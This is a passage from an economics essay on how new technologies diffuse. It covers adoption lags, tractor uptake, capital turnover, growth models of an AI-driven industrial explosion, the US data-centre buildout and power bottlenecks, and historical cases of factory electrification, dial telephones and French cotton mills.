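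Non-Western countries were falling behind Western ones in how much they used new technology. By Comin and Mestieri's trend, they used a technology from 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries, but a technology from 1970 only 26 percent as intensively. In Comin and Mestieri's growth model, the trends in arrival time and intensity of use widened the income gap between the two groups 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, while the actual gap widened 3.9-fold. Late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explained the divergence in the twentieth.

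A country can therefore have every important technology and still be poor. The model does not explain why use stays low, because its measure of intensity combines the effects of taxes, missing roads, scarce credit and anything else that holds back one technology more than others.

### The 2026 estimates

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), updates these estimates. It covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile networks (2G, 3G and 4G). The average lag is 41 years.

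| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag, years | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles (for spinning thread) | 1779 | 117 | 86 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 57 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

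Differences between technologies alone account for 58 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone account for 28 percent. Lags in advanced and developing economies have also converged. For a technology invented in 1820, the fitted trends imply a typical lag of 39 years in advanced economies and 93 years in developing ones. For one invented in 1973, they imply about 14 years in both.

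Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. This is probably too high, because the average includes the advanced economies themselves, which score 100 percent by construction. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 43 percent. The same correction lowers Comin and Mestieri's figure for non-Western countries from 47 to about 36 percent.

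### Have adoption lags collapsed?

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) describes a "striking acceleration" in adoption. Fink and colleagues state in their abstract that the average lag fell from 50 years for inventions before 1950 to 15 years for those after 2000, but the 15 years seems to describe all inventions since 1950. In their detailed estimates, the average lag is 55 years for inventions before 1950 and 16.5 years for those since. Only 3G and 4G date from after 2000, and their average lag, counting each country equally, is about 5 years.

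A fall from 55 years to 16.5 is still large, but some of it comes from how the data are built. A recent technology can enter the data only if it has already spread. The 4G figures end in 2023, 14 years after the first commercial network opened in Norway, so no country's measured lag can exceed 14 years. The same calculation done for spindles in 1793 would have included only the earliest adopters and given an average lag below 14 years instead of 117.

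The starting dates matter even more. Fink and colleagues measure the lag for 4G from its commercial launch, but for solar power from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, and for electric cars from a prototype that General Motors built in 1973. The average lags are 2 years for 4G, 56 for solar power and 37 for electric cars, so the average arrival date is 2011 for 4G and 2010 for the other two. The lags differ because they are measured from different stages of development, and the two long ones include decades of further design work.

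The figures for 2G, 3G and 4G count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. This helps explain why average intensity is 135 percent for 4G and 110 percent for 2G, but only 43 percent for mobile phones. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies have started to close the gap in intensity for technologies invented since 1990, but the only such technologies in their data are 2G, 3G and 4G. Because a new mast adds everyone nearby to the count at once, this is weak evidence that people in poor countries now use new technology as much as people in rich ones.

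Only 57 percent of the estimates passed the tests for plausibility and precision. For personal computers, 63 of 64 passed, but for 2G only 23 of 110 did. The 2G data begin nine years after the launch, perhaps too late to show the bend used to estimate when the technology arrived. Even among the 4G estimates that passed, about a tenth date a country's adoption to at least a year before 4G existed.

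Even with these caveats, technologies have come to spread somewhat faster. Comin and Hobijn found that lags had been shrinking for two centuries, starting long before digital technology. The recent drop is mostly in digital technologies. Among inventions since 1950, the average lag is about 10 years for computers, the internet and mobile technology, and about 39 years for solar power, wind power and electric cars. The use of prototype dates inflates the second figure, but other evidence also suggests that energy technologies spread slowly. According to WIPO, nuclear power took 20 years to reach one percent of its market in France, which was fast for an energy technology, and solar power took more than half a century.

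WIPO's explanation is that technologies spread quickly when they can use existing infrastructure. ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days because the internet was already there, while electric cars needed charging stations. The short lags for digital technologies are therefore a reasonable guide to how soon people can get new software, but a poor one for technology that needs new equipment.

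### Waiting for a better tractor

People can have good reasons to adopt a technology slowly. American farmers bought few tractors before 1940, although the price in the 1920s was about the same as in the 1940s and 1950s. Manuelli and Seshadri give two explanations. The average new tractor more than doubled in quality between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled during the 1940s. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so rising wages made horses more expensive to keep using.

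Early tractors were huge and could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops. Olmstead and Rhode describe how this changed after 1924, when the first general-purpose model went on sale, and how rubber tyres later made tractors faster and longer-lasting. General-purpose models rose from 38 percent of sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940, and within six years of the introduction of rubber tyres, 95 percent of new tractors had them. Many farmers kept horses for jobs that tractors still did badly, and in 1940 about four-fifths of farms with tractors also had horses or mules. *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology* (2018) likewise finds that tractors spread to new tasks as well as to more farmers.

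Expected improvements also make buying early more expensive. Suppose a tractor costs $1,000, loses 10 percent of its usefulness each year, and ties up money that could earn 5 percent interest. If new tractors stay the same, owning one for a year costs $100 in lost value and $50 in interest. If next year's $1,000 model will be 10 percent better, the old one will be worth $818, and the cost of owning it for a year rises from $150 to $232. A farmer who would save $200 a year with today's tractor should wait. If tractors keep improving at that rate, the saving grows to $220 with next year's model and $242 with the one after, so the farmer should buy in two years, when the saving exceeds the $232 cost.

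Manuelli and Seshadri tested this reasoning with a model in which farmers have full information, can rent any machine and face no obstacles to switching. Each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and workers at current prices. The model reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractor numbers between 1910 and 1960. It predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and far too few in every decade if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level. Better tractors therefore sped up adoption on balance, even though the prospect of them gave farmers a reason to wait.

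The close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's settings to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity so that output matched the data in every year. Only the path of tractor numbers between those dates is a real test, and a model with obstacles to adoption might fit it too. An earlier study by Clarke, which they cite, concluded that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not. Imperfect credit markets were one possible reason.

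Farmers also had to change their farms to make a tractor profitable. Olmstead and Rhode cite a survey in North and South Dakota in which 44 percent of tractor buyers had taken on more land, an average of 139 acres each. A farmer who could not buy or rent more land might have had to delay buying a tractor, even when tractors were already good enough.

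## Physical integration of equipment, buildings and power

Economists call a technology embodied when owners can get it only through new equipment or a new building. A farmer who wants a better tractor has to buy one, for example, whereas a software company can send an improvement to every customer overnight. Most progress in power stations, factories and vehicles is embodied, so it spreads only as owners replace or add to their equipment and buildings, and only as fast as suppliers can build them.

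### How long capital lasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published its estimates of assets' average service lives beside those of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. If the total amount of an asset stays steady, the share that owners replace each year is 1 divided by its service life.

| Equipment | Service life, BEA | Service life, BLS | Share replaced each year |
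|---|---|---|---|
| Construction tractors | 8 years | 12 years | 8–13% |
| Farm tractors | 9 years | 14 years | 7–11% |
| Other fabricated metal products | 18 years | 22 years | 5–6% |
| Steam engines and turbines | 32 years | 39 years | about 3% |

BEA assumes service lives of about 31 years for factories and 36 for offices, so turnover of buildings is again about 3 percent a year. Computers go out of use much sooner. Statistics Canada estimates that they lose about half their value each year, compared with 16 percent for process equipment and 14 percent for motors, generators and transformers. At that rate, a computer is worth about 3 percent of its original price after five years. If owners replace it then, turnover is 20 percent a year.

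All these figures are rough. The two American agencies' estimates of the life of a farm tractor differ by more than half, and BLS has called for more research on depreciation, particularly for structures.

Turnover also depends on how good the new equipment is. An owner has already paid for the old machine, so it makes sense to compare its running cost with the cost of buying and running a new one. Suppose an old boiler costs $100,000 a year to run. A replacement costs $500,000 and lasts 20 years, which at 5 percent interest comes to about $40,000 a year. Scrapping the old boiler early pays only if the new one costs less than $60,000 a year to run. The owner would therefore replace it early with a design that halves running costs, but would wait until it wears out if the new design cuts them by only a third.

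Growth also lowers the average age of the capital stock, because additions are new. If the stock grows steadily at rate g and wears out at random at rate δ, the share more than ten years old is e^(−10(g+δ)). With δ at 5 percent, that share is 45 percent when capital grows by 3 percent a year and 14 percent when it grows by 15 percent. An economy growing at the faster rate would have mostly modern equipment, even if owners never scrapped anything early.

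### Why building twice as fast costs more than twice as much

A contractor who has to finish sooner pays overtime, hires less experienced crews and brings in cranes from further away. Electricians and plumbers also get in one another's way. Economists call the extra expenses adjustment costs, and usually assume they rise with the square of the pace of building. If a year's building normally costs $100 million plus $10 million in adjustment costs, doubling the pace raises the year's bill to $200 million plus $40 million, or 2.2 times as much. Quadrupling the pace raises it to $560 million, or 5.1 times as much. When a whole industry speeds up at once, the prices of its materials and equipment also rise.

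Spending more cannot remove all of the delay. Economists call the period between deciding to invest and getting the first useful output "time to build". It can slow investment even when money is plentiful, because investors like to see results before they commit more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this argument about AI. Companies could expand their computing tenfold at a time and decide after each step whether to continue, which is much cheaper than expanding a thousandfold and finding that it was a waste. A thousandfold expansion requires three of these steps, so it takes three years if each step takes one year, but six if each takes two because companies must now build data centres and chip factories.

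### The investment limit

Simple arithmetic limits how fast capital can grow. Let K be the capital stock, Y output, s the share of output invested and δ the depreciation rate. Each year the economy adds sY of new capital and loses δK of old capital. Dividing by K gives

growth of capital = s/v − δ

where v = K/Y is the capital–output ratio. With 20 percent of output invested, a ratio of 2.5 and depreciation of 5 percent, capital grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. The table turns the formula round to show how much investment faster growth would need.

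| Growth of capital | Investment needed if v = 2.5 | Investment needed if v = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% of output | 10% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 19% |
| 15% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 87.5% | 44% |

Raising investment from 20 to 50 percent of output would cut consumption by more than a third, and output would not grow as fast as capital. With a fixed workforce and capital's weight at 0.4, capital growth of 15 percent a year adds only 6 percentage points to output growth. At those rates, the capital–output ratio would double in about eight years, and investing half of output would then expand capital by only 5 percent a year. A determined government might accept the initial sacrifice if output also grew by 15 percent a year, because consumption would then return to its old level in a little over three years.

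A single country can avoid part of this limit by borrowing abroad and importing machines, but the world as a whole cannot. The other way to ease the limit is to lower the capital–output ratio, v. If better technology or longer operating hours let the same machines produce twice as much, v would fall to 1.25, and investing 20 percent of output would expand capital by 11 percent a year. If the fall took ten years, it would also add about 7 percentage points a year to output growth during that decade.

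### Machines that build machines

If robots and AI could do all the work, each new factory could be built with the machines and software needed to run it, so the capital–output ratio would no longer have to rise.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages in which growth might then speed up. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work, and robot factories using today's physical technology double in number about once a year. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. They expect this to start later and go more slowly than progress in AI itself. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robots take perhaps one to four years to do the same. They also expect robots to take longer to build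 more robots than AI takes to improve AI.

Robots that can replace workers could be profitable enough to attract almost unlimited investment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that such a robot could earn a return of 200 percent a year. It also notes that duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours, which shows that physics permits very fast self-copying but not that a factory could do the same. A robot's return is also a poor guide to how fast an economy can grow, because the robot needs tools, buildings, materials and electricity, and the return falls as robots become common.

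Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, allows for those other needs. Binder uses US input–output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, together with data on the capital each industry holds. The method asks for the fastest growth at which production of every good covers all its uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output. Ax is what the industries use up as materials, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and gBx is what they need to expand that capital at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the largest g for which output covers all three uses, with nothing left over for consumption. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

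Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* estimates a maximum growth rate of 0.56 a year, which means doubling in about 15 months, if robots cost $30,000 each and production methods are otherwise unchanged. Running machines almost around the clock raises the maximum to 0.79, or doubling in under 11 months. By the simple formula, an economy with a capital-to-output ratio of 2.5 that reinvested everything would grow by 35 percent a year (1/2.5 − 0.05) and double in two years. Binder's economy grows faster partly because it builds machinery and factories instead of houses, which tie up a lot of capital.

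Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly. That seems too strong. By the series' own figures, the doubling time at current operating hours would rise from about 15 months to just over two years, though that is still extremely fast.

Today's economy produces too few machines to grow at that rate straight away. A small automated sector could still get started without a huge sacrifice. If it grows at rate r and the old economy gives it a fraction f of output each year, it matches the old economy after

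t = ln(1 + rv/f)/r

years. With r at 0.56 and v at 2.5, this takes 4.4 years if f is 13 percent and 8.8 years if f is only 1 percent. A low investment share therefore delays the expansion without stopping it, provided the sector can buy what it needs without driving up prices.

*The AI industrial explosion, part 2* replaces this sketch with a model of 71 industries. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size, because everything needs energy and the energy industry is the slowest to expand of those that matter for growth.

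| Conditions after full automation | Energy output doubles | Energy output quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Machines run for today's hours, consumption stays at today's level | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Machines run around the clock, consumption stays at today's level | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Around the clock, half of output invested, half-year building delay | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Around the clock, 30% of output invested, one-year building delay | 6.7 years | over 10 years |

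Doubling in 4.3 years means average growth of 17.5 percent a year, and doubling in 6.7 years means 11 percent. So even under Binder's assumptions, growth in the first several years is closer to Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent than to annual doubling. These figures measure physical output, which Binder does not try to convert into GDP.

Building delays cost more when growth is fast. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of a factory. If the capital could have grown at 0.8 a year instead, it would have become five times as large in those two years. Most factories today take one to two years to build. Binder assumes that robots working around the clock could build one in three to six months, and cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days.

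### Energy, materials and permission to build

All these calculations start from full automation, whose date is disputed. Binder argues that AI able to do every job a remote worker does could also control robots, because people have operated machines by remote control since the 1940s. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes, for illustration, that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as mental work. If computing grows at 0.2 a year, machines take over physical work ln(10⁷)/0.2, or about 81, years after mental work. If computing doubled every year, the gap would be about 23 years.

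Production could grow greatly even if a few tasks still needed people. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people doing the other tasks could move to that one. The comparable gain in Jones and Tonetti's model is smaller, about 8.5-fold, partly because machines in that model already do most tasks.

Materials look like a modest obstacle in the input–output tables, where mining is only about 1 percent of output. Binder estimates that by the time the economy had doubled several times, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne, which would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77. Oil is a harder problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, and burning coal instead would be disastrous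 for the climate. At today's costs, an economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. One reader objected that the four hours of battery storage assumed in the solar calculation are far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

Industry averages can also hide a bottleneck. Another reader thought that advanced chips might limit growth, since chip factories are complex and have long lead times. Binder considers this unlikely because chips are a small part of the capital needed, but had not studied the question in detail and conceded that such a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector. If nothing can replace the chips, their small share of the cost is weak evidence that they won't limit growth.

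The tables record what a mine or power line costs, but not how long it takes to get permission to build one. US statistics on fixed capital also leave out land, so a model based on them treats suitable sites as free. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the expansion but argues that the expansion will continue, because places that allow robot factories will become much richer than places that do not.

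### The data-centre boom

AI companies are trying to build quickly and on a large scale, with more money than almost any industry has had before. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts put it above $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

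Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $41 billion, with about two-thirds of that spent on computing equipment. Building 183 gigawatts by 2032, along with work on later projects, would cost an average of 3.6 percent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took.

Much of this investment will not last long. The computing equipment in 183 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $5 trillion at today's prices. If companies replaced it every five years, they would get better chips but spend $1 trillion a year just to maintain capacity, or about 2.8 percent of the average GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply.

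In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that data-centre investment has climbed sharply and expect it to rise further, but they see little effect on national productivity so far. Building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them, but by less than the amount spent, because imported equipment doesn't count towards GDP. An earlier Federal Reserve staff paper, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues' *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), assumes that 80 percent of the high-tech equipment is imported. In its central forecast, data centres add 0.9 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2026, measured in current prices, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports.

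Construction itself has been fairly quick. Brandsaas and colleagues studied about 1,700 projects from 2003 to 2025. Those worth more than $250 million took an average of 15 months to get from plan to groundbreaking and another 20 months to finish, and developers abandoned 30 percent of them. Size made surprisingly little difference to building time:

months to build = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(cost in billions of dollars)

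By this formula, a $1 billion project takes 19 months and a $10 billion project takes 24. Few projects in the data were that big, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest recent data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. But GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a wider range for the sites that Epoch tracks, from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

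Plans have grown faster than construction. Developers announced more than $900 billion of projects in the first nine months of 2025, an annual rate of about $1.2 trillion. If a third of these fall through, the industry has to build about $800 billion a year to keep the backlog from growing. Brandsaas and colleagues' central forecast for the end of 2026 was $464 billion. Some backlog is inevitable when plans jump, since projects take about a year to start. But the forecast assumed that projects would move at their historical speed, and there are signs that they cannot. In July 2026, Patrizio reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of that year's planned capacity could be late.

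The wait for electricity is a large part of the problem. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, while the average wait for power is four years. If a developer applies for power on the day construction starts, building the shell instantly would save no time, but halving the wait for power would save two years.

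Equipment for the power supply is scarce too. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey in which large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the biggest took 144 weeks. Developers respond by ordering early. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply their power to Microsoft.

Shortages inside the data centre have shown up mainly in prices. Carollo and colleagues find that prices of direct inputs such as memory chips have risen, and that AI has affected prices enough to raise overall inflation. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that some memory chips will cost as much as 400 percent more by the end of 2026 than in 2024. At five times the price, a given budget buys a fifth as much memory, so spending figures overstate how much capacity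 companies are adding. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a publication of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the higher costs are also passing through to consumer electronics.

### What more money or better design could relieve

A company that outbids its rivals for a transformer gets its data centre sooner by delaying someone else's. Total supply rises only when manufacturers build more production lines, and they need to believe that demand will last. High prices encourage them to expand. Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) reports surging profits at the three largest memory makers. Those profits give them both the means and a reason to add capacity. More money can therefore relieve shortages of chips and transformers, but over years rather than months.

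Better design can help sooner when it needs no new equipment. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a data centre could do the same work for three times as many customers a year later, with the same chips and electricity. This disembodied progress doesn't have to wait for new electrical transformers. The data centre's power connection still matters, because companies can use the savings to run larger models or serve more people.

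A data centre developer with enough money can build a private power plant, although there are also waiting lists for turbines. The developer can also design the data centre to use less power when the grid is busy, much as some of the dairies moved their cleaning to quieter hours. The data centre may then be able to connect to the grid without new lines or power stations.

But flexible design helps only if the connection rules reward it, and American rules are still unsettled. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of a plan by PJM, a large regional grid operator, to sometimes cut power to big users that had not supplied new generation to match their demand. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission thought the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. PJM has since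 proposed to study big users and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

Speeding up such studies mostly involves analysis and procedure, which AI might help with. Howland's *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (2026) describes a queue of about 125 gigawatts of generation and storage at another grid operator, MISO, which would have faced further delay without a rule change. Allsup's *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (2026) finds that developers, who had hoped for a faster federal route, face rules that are more fragmented than ever.

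Local opposition is harder to eliminate through design. A developer can offer neighbours money or quieter cooling equipment, and AI can draft a permit application in an afternoon, but opponents can still go to court. According to a Fox News opinion article that favours faster building, US mines for critical minerals take 7 to 10 years to get permits, and the Resolution Copper project in Arizona spent more than two decades in litigation. Binder's point that projects will move to more permissive places applies well to data centres, which can often serve customers in another state, but copper has to be mined where the deposit is.

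## Organisational integration and the redesign of work

A company can install a new machine and still gain little from it. American factories had electric motors for more than 30 years before manufacturing productivity rose sharply, and AT&T took almost a century to replace its telephone operators with a device from the 1880s. In both cases, much of the work was changing everything around the new machine.

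### Technologies that need further invention

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give the criteria economists commonly use. Such a technology has a lot of room for improvement, has many different uses, goes into many products and processes, and works best in combination with other technologies, including some not yet invented. David and Wright worry that economists apply the label too freely, since economists' lists of such technologies range from the waterwheel to the laser.

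A general-purpose technology yields little unless its users make complementary investments in equipment, training, data and reorganisation. Some of this spending pays for co-invention, the inventions that users make themselves so that the technology is useful to them. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg describe users of microelectronics "wrapping around the integrated circuits their own technical advances". A bank and a steelworks can use the same chip design, but each has to work out how to use it.

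Many valuable technologies require little organisational redesign. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, point out that farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing much else, and that vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly in the mid-twentieth century without significant changes in medical practice. How much redesign AI requires depends on how it is used. A bank can add a fraud detector to its existing payment system, but a shop that wants to send customers goods before they order them has to redesign its whole business.

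### How one change can lower output

In the weak-link model, doing one task better never reduces output. In a connected system it can, because a new method for one task may not fit the old methods for the others. Feigenbaum and Gross illustrate this with a model of a firm that carries out several activities, such as billing and repairs. Each activity has a task of its own and also relies on one task that all of them share. The cost of an activity is

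1 − (α/2) × (how many of its two tasks machines do) − β (only if both tasks use the same method)

where α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of doing both by hand or both by machine. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15.

| What machines do | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| The shared task only | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 |

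Automating only the shared task raises costs by 6 percent, so the same spending produces less than before. Automating everything cuts costs by 24 percent. If the firm has ten activities and converts them one at a time after the shared task, each conversion lowers its average cost by 0.025. The average cost returns to its original level after two conversions and falls below it with the third.

Automating the shared task alone is never profitable when β is larger than α/2, even if the machine is free. Automating everything might be profitable, but a firm with ten activities must then make eleven investments, and it may have too few customers to recover the cost. It can wait for its market to grow or the machines to improve. If α rose to 0.4, automating just the shared task would cut costs from 0.85 to 0.80, and the firm could start there. Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate α or β for a real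 company, so the model shows how a partial change can fail but not how often it does.

### Electric motors and factory layout

Before electricity, a factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

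Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Many owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Later factories used "group drive", with one motor for each cluster of machines, and then "unit drive", with a motor for every machine.

David and Wright explain that unit drive let engineers place machines in the order in which materials moved through the plant, usually on a single floor. The buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Managers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

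The table combines Devine's productivity figures with estimates of electricity's share of factory power. The estimate for the start of the period comes from Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), and the later ones come from David and Wright.

| Period | Electricity's share of factory power | Growth of output per hour worked | Growth of output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
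| 1899–1919 | From under 5% to just over 50% | 1.2% a year | −1.8% a year |
| 1919–29 | From just over 50% to nearly 80% | 5.6% a year | 4.3% a year |

Productivity grew slowly while factories made more than half of the switch to electricity. The gains came in the 1920s, when firms built new plants in which each machine had its own electric motor (unit drive). These gains were unusually widespread, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

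The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In passages that Pethokoukis quotes, David blamed the delay largely on owners who saw no profit in replacing working factories built for steam or water power. The country also had to train architects and engineers to apply the new approach in many kinds of factory. The delay was partly physical, because buildings last for decades, and partly organisational.

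The labour market changed in the 1920s along with motors and factory layouts. The US had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers for longer. Ford was also openly teaching other manufacturers how its moving assembly lines worked. David and Wright think the productivity surge came from the combination of the new factories and the new labour market.

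Britain had a smaller surge in manufacturing productivity than the United States. Growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. Yet Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright see this quick catch-up as the advantage of a follower, which can copy methods that the pioneer has worked out. They suggest that productivity rose less because Britain lacked suitable training and managers with the right experience. The comparison is rough, since Britain was also losing export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s.

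David and Wright warn against using the timing of electrification to predict that of computers, because two adoption curves can look alike by coincidence. David later defended the comparison against sceptics who thought the two technologies had little in common. It is safer to use the comparison as evidence of what can delay the gains than of how long they will take.

### Replacing the telephone operator

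Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was diverting his calls to her husband's rival business. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

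Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross show that nearly everything else in the business depended on this work, so replacing operators with machines involved more than automating one task. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the ticket for the bill and helped callers who had trouble getting through. Customers' telephones had no dials, and a dial with only numbers would not have worked in large cities, where a telephone number consisted of an exchange name and four digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the numbers, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name.

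Each local exchange had to replace its equipment and rewire its building, or sometimes move to a new one. It needed new ways to handle emergency calls and requests for information, and had to issue new telephones and directories. It also used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach customers to dial. Some customers were annoyed at having to do the operator's work. AT&T's costs shifted from wages to equipment, which changed its accounts, and it needed regulators' approval to change its prices.

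Feigenbaum and Gross used census records up to 1940 to see how the workforce changed when smaller cities switched to dial. The number of operators fell by nearly half, and total employment in the local telephone industry by about 30 percent. The companies employed more clerks and mechanics and replaced some electricians with electrical engineers. Each manager supervised far fewer people. These figures support the claim that AT&T reorganised its work as well as replacing operators, although they cover staffing and not the changes to billing or numbering.

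The size of a city mattered because a telephone network has many more possible connections than customers. With Q customers there are

Q(Q − 1)/2

possible connections, which comes to about 2 million for 2,000 customers and just over a billion for 45,000. The larger network has 22.5 times as many customers but about 500 times as many connections. In big cities, operators had to reach more switchboard positions and pass calls through more exchanges, so AT&T's need for operators grew faster than its number of customers. If costs rose in line with possible connections, automatic switching would save about 22 times as much per customer in the larger network. That must exaggerate the difference, since most people only ever call a few of the others, but the saving was clearly greatest in large cities.

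Larger cities tended to switch earlier, which fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly switched, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest.

The 89-year delay between the invention and the last conversion therefore had several causes. AT&T took 30 years to install its first dial telephones, during which it improved the equipment and learned how to fit it into the business. Dial service then reached 60 percent of AT&T's network in only about 20 years. AT&T spent most of the remaining 38 years converting places where the change was worth less.

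### The first French cotton mills

Mechanising cotton spinning required a new kind of workplace. Before the Industrial Revolution, most spinners were women who worked at home, each making one thread at a time. British inventors developed three machines in the 1760s and 1770s that could spin many threads at once. The first, the spinning jenny, roughly tripled what a spinner could produce. Mechanised spinning usually relied on water power, and its expensive machines needed close supervision, so the work had to move into factories.

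Nobody knew how best to build or run a mechanised cotton mill. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, describe some of the difficulties. A mill had to be wide enough for one worker to tend two machines placed back to back, and strong enough to withstand constant vibration. It also needed plenty of daylight, because gas lamps could ignite cotton dust. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but mill owners could not easily do the same, because the production line set the pace and each worker's contribution was hard to measure. Experience of home spinning was of little use. In a sample of 148 French mills, nearly two-thirds of the owners came from trade, banking or commercial jobs.

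Juhász and colleagues collected data on individual French plants from surveys around 1800 and in the 1840s. In 1806, mechanised cotton mills differed enormously in productivity. By 1840 average productivity had risen by 82 percent, mainly because the worst mills had closed and better ones had opened. Improvements at bad mills contributed almost nothing.

Suppose half the mills in an industry produce 50 units per worker and the other half produce 100, for an average of 75. If new mills that produce 100 replace the less productive half, average productivity rises by a third, even though the best mills have not improved. In this way, an industry can keep gaining from a technology for decades after adopting it.

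Metallurgy and paper making, the comparison industries, also adopted new technology from Britain in this period, but they had worked in plants for centuries and could fit the new equipment into their existing production. Productivity rose by 68 percent in metallurgy and 33 percent in paper making, among more and less productive plants alike. Because productivity in metallurgy grew almost as fast as in cotton spinning without the need to reorganise, the evidence that organisation mattered comes from which cotton mills accounted for the growth rather than from its size.

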